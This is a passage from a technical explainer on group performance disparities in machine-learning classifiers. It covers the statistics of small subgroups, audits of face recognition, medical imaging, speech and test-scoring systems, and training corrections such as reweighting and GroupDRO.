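|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: ordinary training | 62.6% | 76.4% | 3.3% |
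| CelebA: worst-group training | 89.0% | 61.5% | 8.0% |
| Waterbirds: ordinary training | 69.1% | 60.7% | 12.9% |
| Waterbirds: worst-group training | 78.6% | 70.9% | 9.1% |

On CelebA, the worst-performing group is blond men, and a model can correctly identify more of them by labelling more people blond. People without blond hair outnumber blond people almost six to one, so even a small rise in the false positive rate lowers precision a lot. On Waterbirds, all three measures improved, probably because ordinary training produces a model that often misclassifies both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A model that relies less on the background makes fewer of both mistakes.

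### Choosing a model without attribute labels

Designers usually decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on held-out validation data. If those data have no attribute labels, worst-group accuracy cannot be calculated. Yang and colleagues compared substitute metrics by using each one to choose a stopping point, then measuring how far worst-group test accuracy fell below its value at the best stopping point.

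| Points lost against the oracle | Choosing by worst-class accuracy | Choosing by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.8 | 15.0 |

Across all 12 datasets in the benchmark, the losses averaged 2.4 and 10.2 points. Worst-class accuracy does well even though it cannot detect a rare attribute group, and much of its advantage probably comes from class imbalance. The four datasets with the largest losses in the right-hand column have uneven labels (normalised entropy between 0.45 and 0.67), while the other two are nearly balanced. Worst-class accuracy is therefore likely to help less when classes are balanced.

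*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) explains why overall accuracy is a poor guide when the validation data contain the same bias as the training data. A model that does not fully exploit the bias gets a lower validation score, so the designer tends to reject it even if it would generalise better.

### How small a group is too small

A measured accuracy is only an estimate. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set has n members of that group, the standard error is

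√(p · (1 − p) / n)

| Test examples at 80% accuracy | Standard error, in points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 69% to 91% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 74% to 86% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 79% to 81% |

Classifier 1's 17-point gap between men and women has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two classifiers' accuracies on women, 75% and 73%, differ by only four patients, which is too few to show which classifier is better for women.

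An error rate within one label depends on even fewer people. If only five members of a group of 50 are ill, each missed patient raises the false-negative rate by 20 percentage points. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), a study of risk prediction, attributes highly variable estimates to groups having fewer than ten false negatives. A method that drew on additional patient data still produced a useful estimate for Black patients, who had 11 false negatives, but the interval for American Indian and Alaska Native patients remained too wide to be informative.

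*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) turns the problem round and calculates how large a disparity must be before a test can detect it in a group of a given size. The paper does this for the fraction of negative predictions, but the idea also works for accuracy. Suppose accuracy is known to be 80% elsewhere, and the hospital tests at the 5% level whether a group does worse:

| Group size | Highest accuracy that counts as significantly worse |
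|---|---|
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 50 | 68% |
| 500 | 77% |

In a group of five patients, the classifier would have to be wrong about four of them for the gap to be significant. Finding no significant gap in a small group is therefore weak evidence that the classifier serves that group well. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) concludes that broad representation matters at least as much in the test set as in the training set. In its case study of young offenders, the results were often too uncertain to support any statement about fairness, even after the researchers excluded the smallest groups.

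### The lowest of many scores

Another problem with worst-group accuracy is that the lowest of many uncertain scores is probably low partly by chance. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is exactly 80% on every group, and each group has 50 test examples. The lowest measured accuracy will be about 77% on average with two groups, 71% with ten and 65% with a hundred.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets with an adjustable number of groups, recommends a measure based on the three worst-performing groups instead of only the worst one. In its most varied setting, models chosen using this measure almost always gave fairer results.

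Other summaries of disparity are also too high on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves this for several of them, including the variance of accuracy between groups, and warns that designers may sacrifice accuracy to close a gap that is partly noise. A correction for the variance, which *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces to work on combining medical and social studies, subtracts the part that sampling error would produce:

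corrected variance = observed variance − average of the groups' squared standard errors

If the result is negative, the convention is to report zero. For the groups of 50 above, sampling error alone produces a variance of 0.0032 on average, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The correction removes this variance on average.

Testing more groups for significant differences also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 groups are equally well served and the tests are independent, testing each at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

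Combining attributes makes groups smaller and more numerous. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and six are Hispanic women over 80. Sex, age and ethnicity together define 32 groups, eight of which have fewer than ten members. Evaluators often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

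Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate the performance on all the groups together with a regression:

performance on group g = baseline + effects of its attributes + effects of their combinations

A penalty keeps each effect small unless the data support it. The estimate for the six women then also uses data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other patients over 80. On the diabetes data and a speech-recognition dataset, this method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups. However, it biases the estimates somewhat towards what the larger groups have in common. If the classifier failed only on Hispanic women over 80, six patients might not be enough to change the estimate much.

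*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues for reporting a confidence interval for each group, because a single number would not show how uncertain the estimate is for a very small group.

### Which groups to compare

IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of regulators, recommends that training and test data represent the equipment and sites that a medical device will encounter in use, as well as sex and race. It advises manufacturers to consider collecting age and sex even when the model does not need them, so that users can see how performance varies. If manufacturers cannot reasonably include enough data from a group, they should tell users and consider further measures, such as extra testing where the device will be used.

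The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends in draft guidance that manufacturers report results for subgroups defined by characteristics such as disease severity, demographics and imaging equipment. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation, and that these should generally differ from the sites that supplied the development data. It also recommends that manufacturers explain why any relevant characteristic is missing from the data.

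*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that recorded attributes such as age and sex often do not capture the main influences on a medical classifier's performance, and so show only small gaps between groups. It proposes algorithms that search for groups of similar images on which the classifier does badly. To check whether such a search works, the researchers added artificial marks to some images, creating groups on which they knew the classifier's true performance.

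A group found this way needs to be tested again on new data. Because the search selects groups with low measured accuracy, chance is likely to have made the problem look worse than it is.

### Missing and mistaken attribute labels

Many organisations do not record attributes such as race, so evaluators often infer them from a proxy such as a person's name or address. Even a fairly accurate proxy can mislead when one group is small. Suppose the hospital guesses each patient's sex and is wrong about a random 10% of men and 10% of women. It then records 180 women and 80 men as women, and 720 men and 20 women as men. Classifier 1's accuracy now appears to be 80.2% for women and 91.5% for men, so the measured gap shrinks from 17 points to 11.

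*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) analyses this mixing in regressions that use inferred race and finds that the errors pull estimated disparities towards the majority group, even when the proxy is highly accurate overall. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) finds that the error in the measured disparity is proportional to both the proxy's error rates and the true disparity. A proxy is therefore least reliable when the true disparity is largest, and the paper advises trusting the result only if the proxy is accurate and the true disparity is small.

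The proxy's accuracy alone does not determine how well it estimates the gap, because its mistakes may not be random. If the 20 women recorded as men were all patients whom Classifier 1 misdiagnosed, perhaps because their images were unusual, the measured gap would be only 3.5 points, even though the proxy would still be correct for 90% of patients. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes an earlier result showing that a more accurate proxy does not necessarily give a better estimate of the gap in true-positive rates.

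Some people's attributes may also be missing, and which ones are missing can change both the disparity an audit measures and the correction it recommends. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) calls for auditors to publish a baseline alongside such changes. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a changed recommendation is due to the missing labels or to ordinary variation between runs.

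### Noise, bias and variance

Once a gap is established, the remedy depends on its cause. Chen and colleagues split a group's expected error into three parts, imagining that the designer repeats the training on many random datasets of the same size:

- Noise is the error of the best possible predictor, which no model can avoid with the available features.
- Bias is the extra error of the model's typical prediction, the one it makes most often across the datasets.
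- Variance is the further error that comes from predictions changing with the dataset.

(In classification, variance can be negative, because a change sometimes corrects a typical prediction that was wrong.)

The gap between two groups is then

|difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance|

The earlier scanner examples fit this scheme. If the portable scanner produces blurrier images, the 15-point gap is a difference in noise. If it shifts every reading and the model does not know which scanner took the image, the compromise threshold adds bias. Having few portable images to learn from adds variance. Suppose repeated training gave these results for Classifier 1:

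| Error, in points | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 8 | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| Men | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Difference | 2 | 4 | 11 | 17 |

Training on more X-rays of women could remove up to 11 points of this gap. A more flexible model, or one that is given the patient's sex as an input, could remove another 4. Removing the last 2 would require better images or additional measurements, such as a blood test, unless the hospital was willing to make the classifier worse for men.

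Variance is fairly easy to estimate by retraining on random subsets of the data. Noise and bias are hard to separate when each example has many features, but two models that use the same features have the same noise, so it cancels out when their errors are compared. If a more flexible model has less error after allowing for variance, the simpler one was biased.

A learning curve is a practical test of whether more data would help. The designer trains on subsets of increasing size, measures each group's error and fits Rolf and colleagues' scaling law without its term for other groups' data. The constant in the fitted law combines the noise with any remaining bias. More data should help if the women's error is still falling at the full size of the dataset, but more of the same data will not help if the error has levelled off. Extrapolating the curve is risky, though, as Rolf and colleagues'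 unstable fits showed.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to a random forest that predicted who earned more than $50,000 in the Adult dataset. The classifier missed 45% of the high-earning women and 39% of the high-earning men. That gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, and the fitted curves predicted that a gap of about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. The false positive rates were 3% for women and 11% for men, and the curves predicted that this 8-point gap would remain even with unlimited data.

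Searching for subsets of the data with unusually large gaps in error rates between groups can suggest which extra measurements might help. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, one income classifier missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. The available features may explain men's pay better than women's in these jobs. If so, finer job categories could narrow the gap.

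In a third dataset, the task was to predict the rating that goes with a book review. The average squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The curves suggested that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate the difference.

### Gaps that imitate an imbalance

A classifier can perform worse on a minority group for reasons unrelated to the group's share of the training data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor generally performs differently on different groups, however large and representative the dataset.

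Differing disease rates are one cause of performance gaps between groups. If half the men but only 10% of the women are ill, the class prior lowers detection only for women. In the one-number X-ray model, the most accurate classifier that knows each patient's sex then detects 84% of ill men and 46% of ill women, even if the archive has a million women. A threshold of 0 for both sexes would equalise detection but leave precision much lower for women. Chen and colleagues cite a general result that when groups differ in how common the label is, an imperfect classifier cannot be calibrated in every group and also equalise several error rates.

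One group may also have more difficult cases. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95% of clear X-rays and 70% of borderline ones, whatever the patient's sex. If 20% of men's images and 60% of women's are borderline, its accuracy is 90% for men and 80% for women.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation for such cases, which reweights the whole test population so that a chosen variable, here the type of image, has the same distribution as in the group of interest. With 60% borderline images, accuracy in the reweighted population is 80%, the same as for women, so the type of image explains the gap. They tried the method on US census survey data, with race and ethnicity as the attribute. Controlling for the features explained more of the performance differences between groups when predicting income than when predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

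The method can also hide a real training problem. The classifier might do badly on borderline images because most of them show women and the archive contains few women. Accuracy would still be equal for men and women within each type of image, so the controlled gap would be zero. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the controlled results alongside the ordinary ones.

Biased labels are harder to detect. Suppose doctors overlooked the disease in 30 of the 100 ill women in the test set and recorded them as healthy. A perfect classifier would flag all 100, but the hospital would count 30 of them as false positives and measure the classifier's accuracy for women as 85%. A classifier that had learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes would score 100% while missing 30 ill women. If the training records contained the same mistakes, collecting more records would only teach the classifier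 to repeat the mistakes more reliably. Pfohl and colleagues point out that no one can detect such errors from the data without some knowledge of how the bias arose. The hospital could learn this by, for example, giving a sample of the women a more reliable test.

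## Disparities found in face analysis, medicine, speech and test scoring

The hospital in the earlier examples owns its archive, so it can retrain its classifier on more X-rays of women and see whether the gap between the sexes closes. Auditors of commercial systems can rarely do this, so they must infer the cause of a gap from the pattern of errors in the system's answers to their test cases.

### Labelling faces as female or male

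The best-known audit of this kind tested software that labels a face as female or male. Gender is the label here and skin type is the attribute, so darker-skinned women are a cell. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of them. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of each group that received the wrong label:

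| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper calls these figures one minus the positive predictive value, but they add up to the overall error rates only when read as shares of each group's faces.)

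Attribute imbalance is a plausible cause. In IJB-A, a public collection of faces, 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, another collection, the figures were 86% and 7%. Women were a minority class in IJB-A, making up about a quarter of the people. *Gender Shades* reports that the companies' documentation did not mention what training data they used, but if they trained on similar collections, dark skin was a rare attribute in their data.

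A shortage of dark training faces does not seem to explain all the errors. Face++ mislabelled a third of the darker women but almost none of the darker men. A system that simply classified dark faces poorly would probably make mistakes on both sexes. Face++ seems to have labelled dark faces "male" too readily, much as a shared threshold gives wrong results when one scanner shifts every reading. Microsoft's and IBM's systems did worse on darker faces of both sexes, which fits a shortage of examples better.

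Image quality was another possible cause, since the European photographs tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose photographs had a resolution comparable to the European ones. Microsoft's product mislabelled 24% of the darker women in that group and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so their error rate of zero is imprecise, but the gap is too large for the photographs alone to explain.

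*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same benchmark. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on the same group. The improvements show that better software could classify most of these faces correctly, but we cannot tell from them whether the companies added training images, moved a threshold or replaced the model.

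### Matching faces in the NIST tests

In face recognition, a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. Raising the threshold for the similarity score gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. NIST, the US standards agency, found in 2019 that most algorithms' error rates differed between demographic groups.

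NIST's current test of database searches, described in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), uses about 858,000 visa-style photographs and a database of border photographs of about 350,000 people. It divides people into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth, using region of birth because NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity. NIST gives each algorithm a single threshold, set so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database wrongly return someone.

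The false-positive rate for other groups depends heavily on the algorithm. In one of NIST's examples, the rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women, with false positives in roughly 40% of searches. In another, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. False-negative rates vary much less between groups.

Some of the 200-fold difference comes from the database. False matches mostly occur within a group, and the database holds 94,115 East Asian women but 27,994 Eastern European women. An East Asian woman therefore has 3.4 times as many people to be mistaken for, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained. Being rare in the database lowers a group's false-positive rate, which is the opposite of the effect of being rare in the training data.

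The differences are also large when the software compares just two photographs. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST scientist, gives these false-match rates for one algorithm from 2023, again with one threshold for everybody:

| Group | False matches |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

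Poor photography cannot be the main reason, because these comparisons used good portraits, though it matters more for false negatives. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cites underexposed photographs of dark skin and cameras at the wrong angle for very tall or short people as examples.

NIST is less consistent about the role of training data. The leaderboard's explanatory slides say that false positive rates vary because developers do not train on diverse data or train their algorithms to equalise the rates. The other page says only that under-representation "can" produce such differences, and attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity between faces. NIST tests submitted algorithms as black boxes, so neither statement is based on a comparison of training sets.

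Grother's talk offers indirect evidence that the makeup of the training data matters. Some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates on Chinese faces, which would make sense if their developers trained on more Chinese faces. Imbalanced training data is unlikely to fully explain the lower accuracy for women, since Albiero and colleagues found that accuracy usually stayed higher for men even when the training data had equal numbers of each sex.

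Whom an error harms depends on how the operator uses the software. At a locked door, a false negative inconveniences the person who has to try again. When a stadium checks faces against a watchlist, nearly everyone who passes the camera is not on the list, so false positives harm bystanders. NIST cites the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

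### A British police database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a more balanced test, done for the UK government, of the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers with the same set of cameras and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with about 30,000 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two sexes. Unequal numbers of custody images therefore could not cause a gap between groups.

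With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Differences appeared when the laboratory set a threshold:

| | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | Right person found, threshold 0.8 | False positive, threshold 0.8 | False positive, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
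| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% | 20.9% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 6.2% |

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, and missed matches were most common for Black men. At 0.8 missed matches were rare in every group, but false positives were more common for Black women and Asian people.

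Part of this pattern depends on where the threshold is set. Asian men had fewer misses than Black men but more false positives, as they would if their similarity scores were generally higher. A separate threshold for each group could narrow that gap, but it would help Black women less. They had slightly more misses than white women at a threshold of 0.9 and far more false positives at 0.8, so the software was worse at telling Black women apart from one another. Too few Black women in the training data could explain this, but the laboratory's report does not describe that data.

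A letter published by the UK Parliament repeats the widely quoted claim that, at certain settings, the software wrongly matches Asian people 100 times as often as white people. The ratio comes from rates of 4.0% and 0.04% at a threshold of 0.8. The standard error of the white rate is also 0.04 percentage points, as expected if a single volunteer accounted for every false positive in that group. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. At a threshold of 0.75, with many more errors to count, the rates were 18.6% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 8.

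The person at risk in these searches is the one whose custody image comes back, not the one in the photograph that police submit. The laboratory estimated who would be at risk if the people searched for matched the profile of people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false top candidates, while White men would make up 69% and 29% respectively.

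Trained staff review the candidates before police act, but the laboratory did not test how many mistakes they catch. The parliamentary letter mentions allegations that misidentification led to the wrongful arrest of men from minority ethnic groups. A threshold can also be a policy choice. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version of a system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully argued for keeping the one they knew to be biased.

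The tested software dates from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory also tested an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national service. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), this algorithm has settings with high accuracy and no significant demographic variation. Over a range of thresholds, it found the right person every time and returned no false positives in any group, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Large gaps between groups are therefore not inevitable, at least on clear photographs. Police often search with images from CCTV or doorbell cameras, and a perfect score is much less likely on those.

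### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Medical researchers often train classifiers themselves on public archives, so they can see the training data. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used 707,626 X-rays from three archives. They counted an underdiagnosis whenever a classifier gave the label "no finding" to a patient who had an abnormality, an error that could delay treatment.

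In MIMIC-CXR, the archive that records race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women, had even higher rates.

Under-representation is a weak explanation for several of these gaps. Nearly half of the images in MIMIC-CXR come from women. When Alloula and colleagues varied the shares of women and of non-white patients in training data from the same archive, accuracy hardly changed, though they tested detection of only one condition.

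Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis, meaning fewer healthy patients were flagged as ill. This suggests that the classifier's threshold is wrong for those groups, because a classifier that had learned too little about a group would probably make more errors of both kinds. Different disease rates can produce this pattern, for example if young patients are more often healthy and the classifier can tell from the image that a patient is young.

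In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) also object that the test images come from the same archives as the training images, so they share any bias in who got an X-ray and how it was labelled. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' written reports. If the software or the radiologists made more mistakes for one group, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

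To check whether some groups' X-rays are simply harder to read, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models with board-certified radiologists on the same images in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. The models had learned from X-rays paired with written reports instead of from a fixed list of labels. Across five datasets, the models underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than the radiologists did, and Black women had some of the highest underdiagnosis rates. Difficult images alone would have affected the radiologists too. The comparison does not separate the effect of having too few examples from the effect of bias in the reports.

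### Skin lesions on dark skin

The evidence for attribute imbalance is stronger in dermatology. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions from 570 patients. Tissue examination had confirmed every diagnosis, which largely rules out biased labels in the test set. They also matched patients with the darkest and lightest skin by type of diagnosis, age and sex, so different disease rates were unlikely to cause a gap in performance between the two groups.

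They tested three classifiers that distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.50 is no better than guessing:

| Classifier | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Trained on HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so changing the threshold could not close these gaps. The researchers then trained DeepDerm and the HAM10000 classifier further on some of the new, more diverse images, and the gap between light and dark skin closed. This is direct evidence that the classifiers had lacked suitable examples, but it doesn't prove that skin tone alone was responsible, because the new images also had more reliable labels and included uncommon diseases. All three classifiers did poorly even on light skin, which suggests that the whole test set differed from their training images.

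Missing a malignant lesion is the more dangerous error. The dermatologists in the study were also less accurate on dark skin, so a doctor's review may not catch all of the software's mistakes.

### Black and white speakers

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The recordings came to 19.8 hours. The measure was the word error rate:

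word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

The average word error rate across the five speech recognition systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Black men had the highest rate, 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women. At an error rate of 0.41, a voice assistant or dictation program gets about two words in five wrong, so it may be practically useless to the speaker.

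The recordings came from different places and interview projects, so sound quality or subject matter might have contributed to the gap. Koenecke and colleagues compared recordings matched for the speaker's age and sex and the length of the clip. They also compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, and the error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high. Vocabulary and grammar cannot explain this gap, so the researchers concluded that the systems had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm, probably because their training audio contained too little African American speech. They could not check this because the companies' training data was not public.

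### High-scoring English learners

Test-scoring data can combine attribute imbalance with class imbalance. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied short answers that human raters had scored 0, 1 or 2 on a California science test for eighth-graders. English learners wrote about 14.2% of the answers. On the median question, 3.76% of English learners' answers received the top score, so their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of all answers. Among questions with around 200 answers from English learners, about 60% had ten or fewer top-scoring answers from that group.

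A test set with so few cases would not give reliable results. The researchers therefore chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each, kept large test sets, and trained on only 1% of the available training data. That left roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring learners per question, by the paper's counts. They trained the language model BERT to predict the scores ten times for each question.

Their measure compares two gaps:

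amplification = gap in top-score rates by the model − gap in top-score rates by the human raters

Each gap is the rate for other students minus the rate for learners. If the raters gave top scores to 30% of other students and 10% of learners, and the model gave them to 31% and 10%, the amplification would be 1 percentage point. The actual amplification was between 0.7 and 1.6 points, widening the raters' gap by 3.4% to 9.0%. The effect was statistically significant for all five questions but small.

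As the made-up figures show, amplification can occur even if no learner loses a top score, because the model may instead be too generous to other students. Wang and colleagues divide it into these parts:

amplification = (extra top scores for others − extra top scores for learners) + (missed top scores for learners − missed top scores for others)

They argue that the model misses good answers in unfamiliar English, but they report only the total. If they are right, the model disadvantages students who know the science but write about it differently from most of their classmates.

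Rarity of the attribute is only one possible reason. Learners' answers are recognisable from their language. Among answers with the same score, a simple classifier could separate learners' answers from others with an AUROC of about 0.8. A model that detects this difference can also use a separate class prior for learners, whose answers rarely earn the top score. This could happen even if learners wrote half of the answers.

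In one experiment, the researchers added 20 real top-scoring answers by learners to the training data for each question:

| Question | Amplification before, in points | Amplification after, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 |

It fell for three questions and barely changed for the other two. The results varied between runs by 0.4 to 1.3 points, so single rows are not reliable. The experiment also cannot distinguish the two explanations. Adding twenty answers raises the number of learners by only about a tenth but doubles or quintuples the number of top-scoring learners, so it changes the prior within the group much more than it changes the group's share.

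Biased labels are harder to rule out here than in the skin-lesion study, because the human scores are both the model's training labels and the standard for judging it. If the raters marked learners down for their English, a model that copied the raters exactly would have an amplification of zero.

### Why an audit alone cannot identify the cause

Suppose an outside auditor tests a commercial X-ray classifier whose training data is secret. It correctly classifies 84% of men and 69% of women, with the same rates for ill and healthy patients. At least three different histories would produce these numbers:

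- The company trained on so few women that the classifier never learned which details matter in their X-rays.
- The company trained on equal numbers of men and women, but women's images in the test set are blurrier.
- The classifier is right about 84% of both sexes, but 22% of the women's test labels are wrong.

Only the first explanation calls for more X-rays of women, and the auditor cannot test that explanation by retraining the classifier on a different mix of X-rays. Even a published count of women in the training data would not settle the question, because under-representation alone does not necessarily harm a group.

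An outside auditor can check the quality of the test images and labels, but needs the system's scores as well as its decisions to find out whether a threshold is at fault. In the 2017 gender audit, Microsoft and Face++ returned only "female" or "male", so *Gender Shades* could not examine how a different threshold would have changed the results for darker-skinned women.

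## Which corrections work for rare classes and which for rare attributes

A hospital that cannot collect more X-rays can still change how it trains its classifier on the ones it has. Researchers designed most methods for doing this to handle rare classes or spurious correlations. Whether a method also helps a rare attribute depends on which groups it balances and which part of the model it changes.

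### Changing the weight of each example

Resampling changes how often each example appears in training, by repeating examples from small groups or discarding some from large ones. Reweighting leaves the dataset alone and multiplies each example's loss instead. To give k groups the same total weight, each example in group g gets the weight

n / (k · n_g)

The groups can be the classes or the cells. For the three unbalanced X-ray datasets, the weights are:

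| | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Spurious correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing classes: healthy | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Balancing classes: ill | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Balancing cells: cells of 4,500 images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Balancing cells: cells of 500 images | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With class imbalance, an image gets the same weight whether we balance the classes or the cells. In the other two datasets, each class already has 5,000 images, so balancing the classes changes nothing. The hospital would have to balance the cells, which it can do only if it recorded which scanner took each image.

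Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), Sagawa and colleagues' method for the worst-group objective, weights each group by its loss instead of its size. At each step it multiplies each group's weight q_g by e^(η · L_g), rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model to reduce Σ q_g · L_g. Here L_g is the group's loss, and the constant η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose η is 0.01 and two groups start with equal weights, and their losses stay at 0.3 and 0.6. The second group would have 57% of the weight after 100 steps and 95% after 1,000.

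GroupDRO gives a rare group little extra weight if the model already does well on it. But a group whose images are blurry keeps gaining weight even when no model could do better on it.

### Changing the last layer or the scores

Last-layer retraining takes an ordinarily trained network, freezes its representation, and replaces the final linear classifier with a new one trained on balanced data. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains the new classifier on held-out validation data, while classifier retraining (CRT) resamples the training data. Both take little compute because a linear classifier has few parameters. But the new layer can only recombine features that the network already computes, so it cannot use a detail that matters in portable images if the network never learned to detect it.

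Logit adjustment leaves the network alone and corrects its scores for the class frequencies. It can also take account of an attribute. If the attribute and the core features are independent among examples with the same label, the adjustment that removes both the class term and the attribute term of the decomposition is

adjusted logit of y = logit of y − ln P_train(y | a)

In the dataset with a spurious correlation, 90% of the patients with portable images are ill, so the adjustment lowers the score for "ill" relative to "healthy" on that scanner. In the dataset with attribute imbalance, half the patients on each scanner are ill, so the adjustment subtracts the same amount from both scores and no prediction changes. Zhou and colleagues' class- and attribute-aware adjustment for long-tailed data is of this kind. Correcting for training frequencies cannot make up for features that a model estimated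 badly from too few examples.

### Why weights fade in very large models

Large networks often go on training after they classify every training example correctly. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, examined what different corrections do in this late phase. They combined three of them in a single loss for two classes:

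loss = ω · ln(1 + e^ι · e^(−Δ · m))

The model's score in favour of the true label is m, which is positive when the prediction is right. The weight ω is the ordinary reweighting factor, ι shifts the score, and Δ scales it. ω, ι and Δ can each differ between classes or, in the version for groups, between cells.

Once every m is large and positive, the loss is close to

e^(ln ω + ι − Δ · m)

A weight of 9 adds ln 9 = 2.2 to the exponent. That matters when m is 3 but is negligible when m is 300, and m keeps growing because larger scores always reduce the loss. An additive adjustment also becomes negligible as m grows, but the effect of the multiplicative adjustment grows with m.

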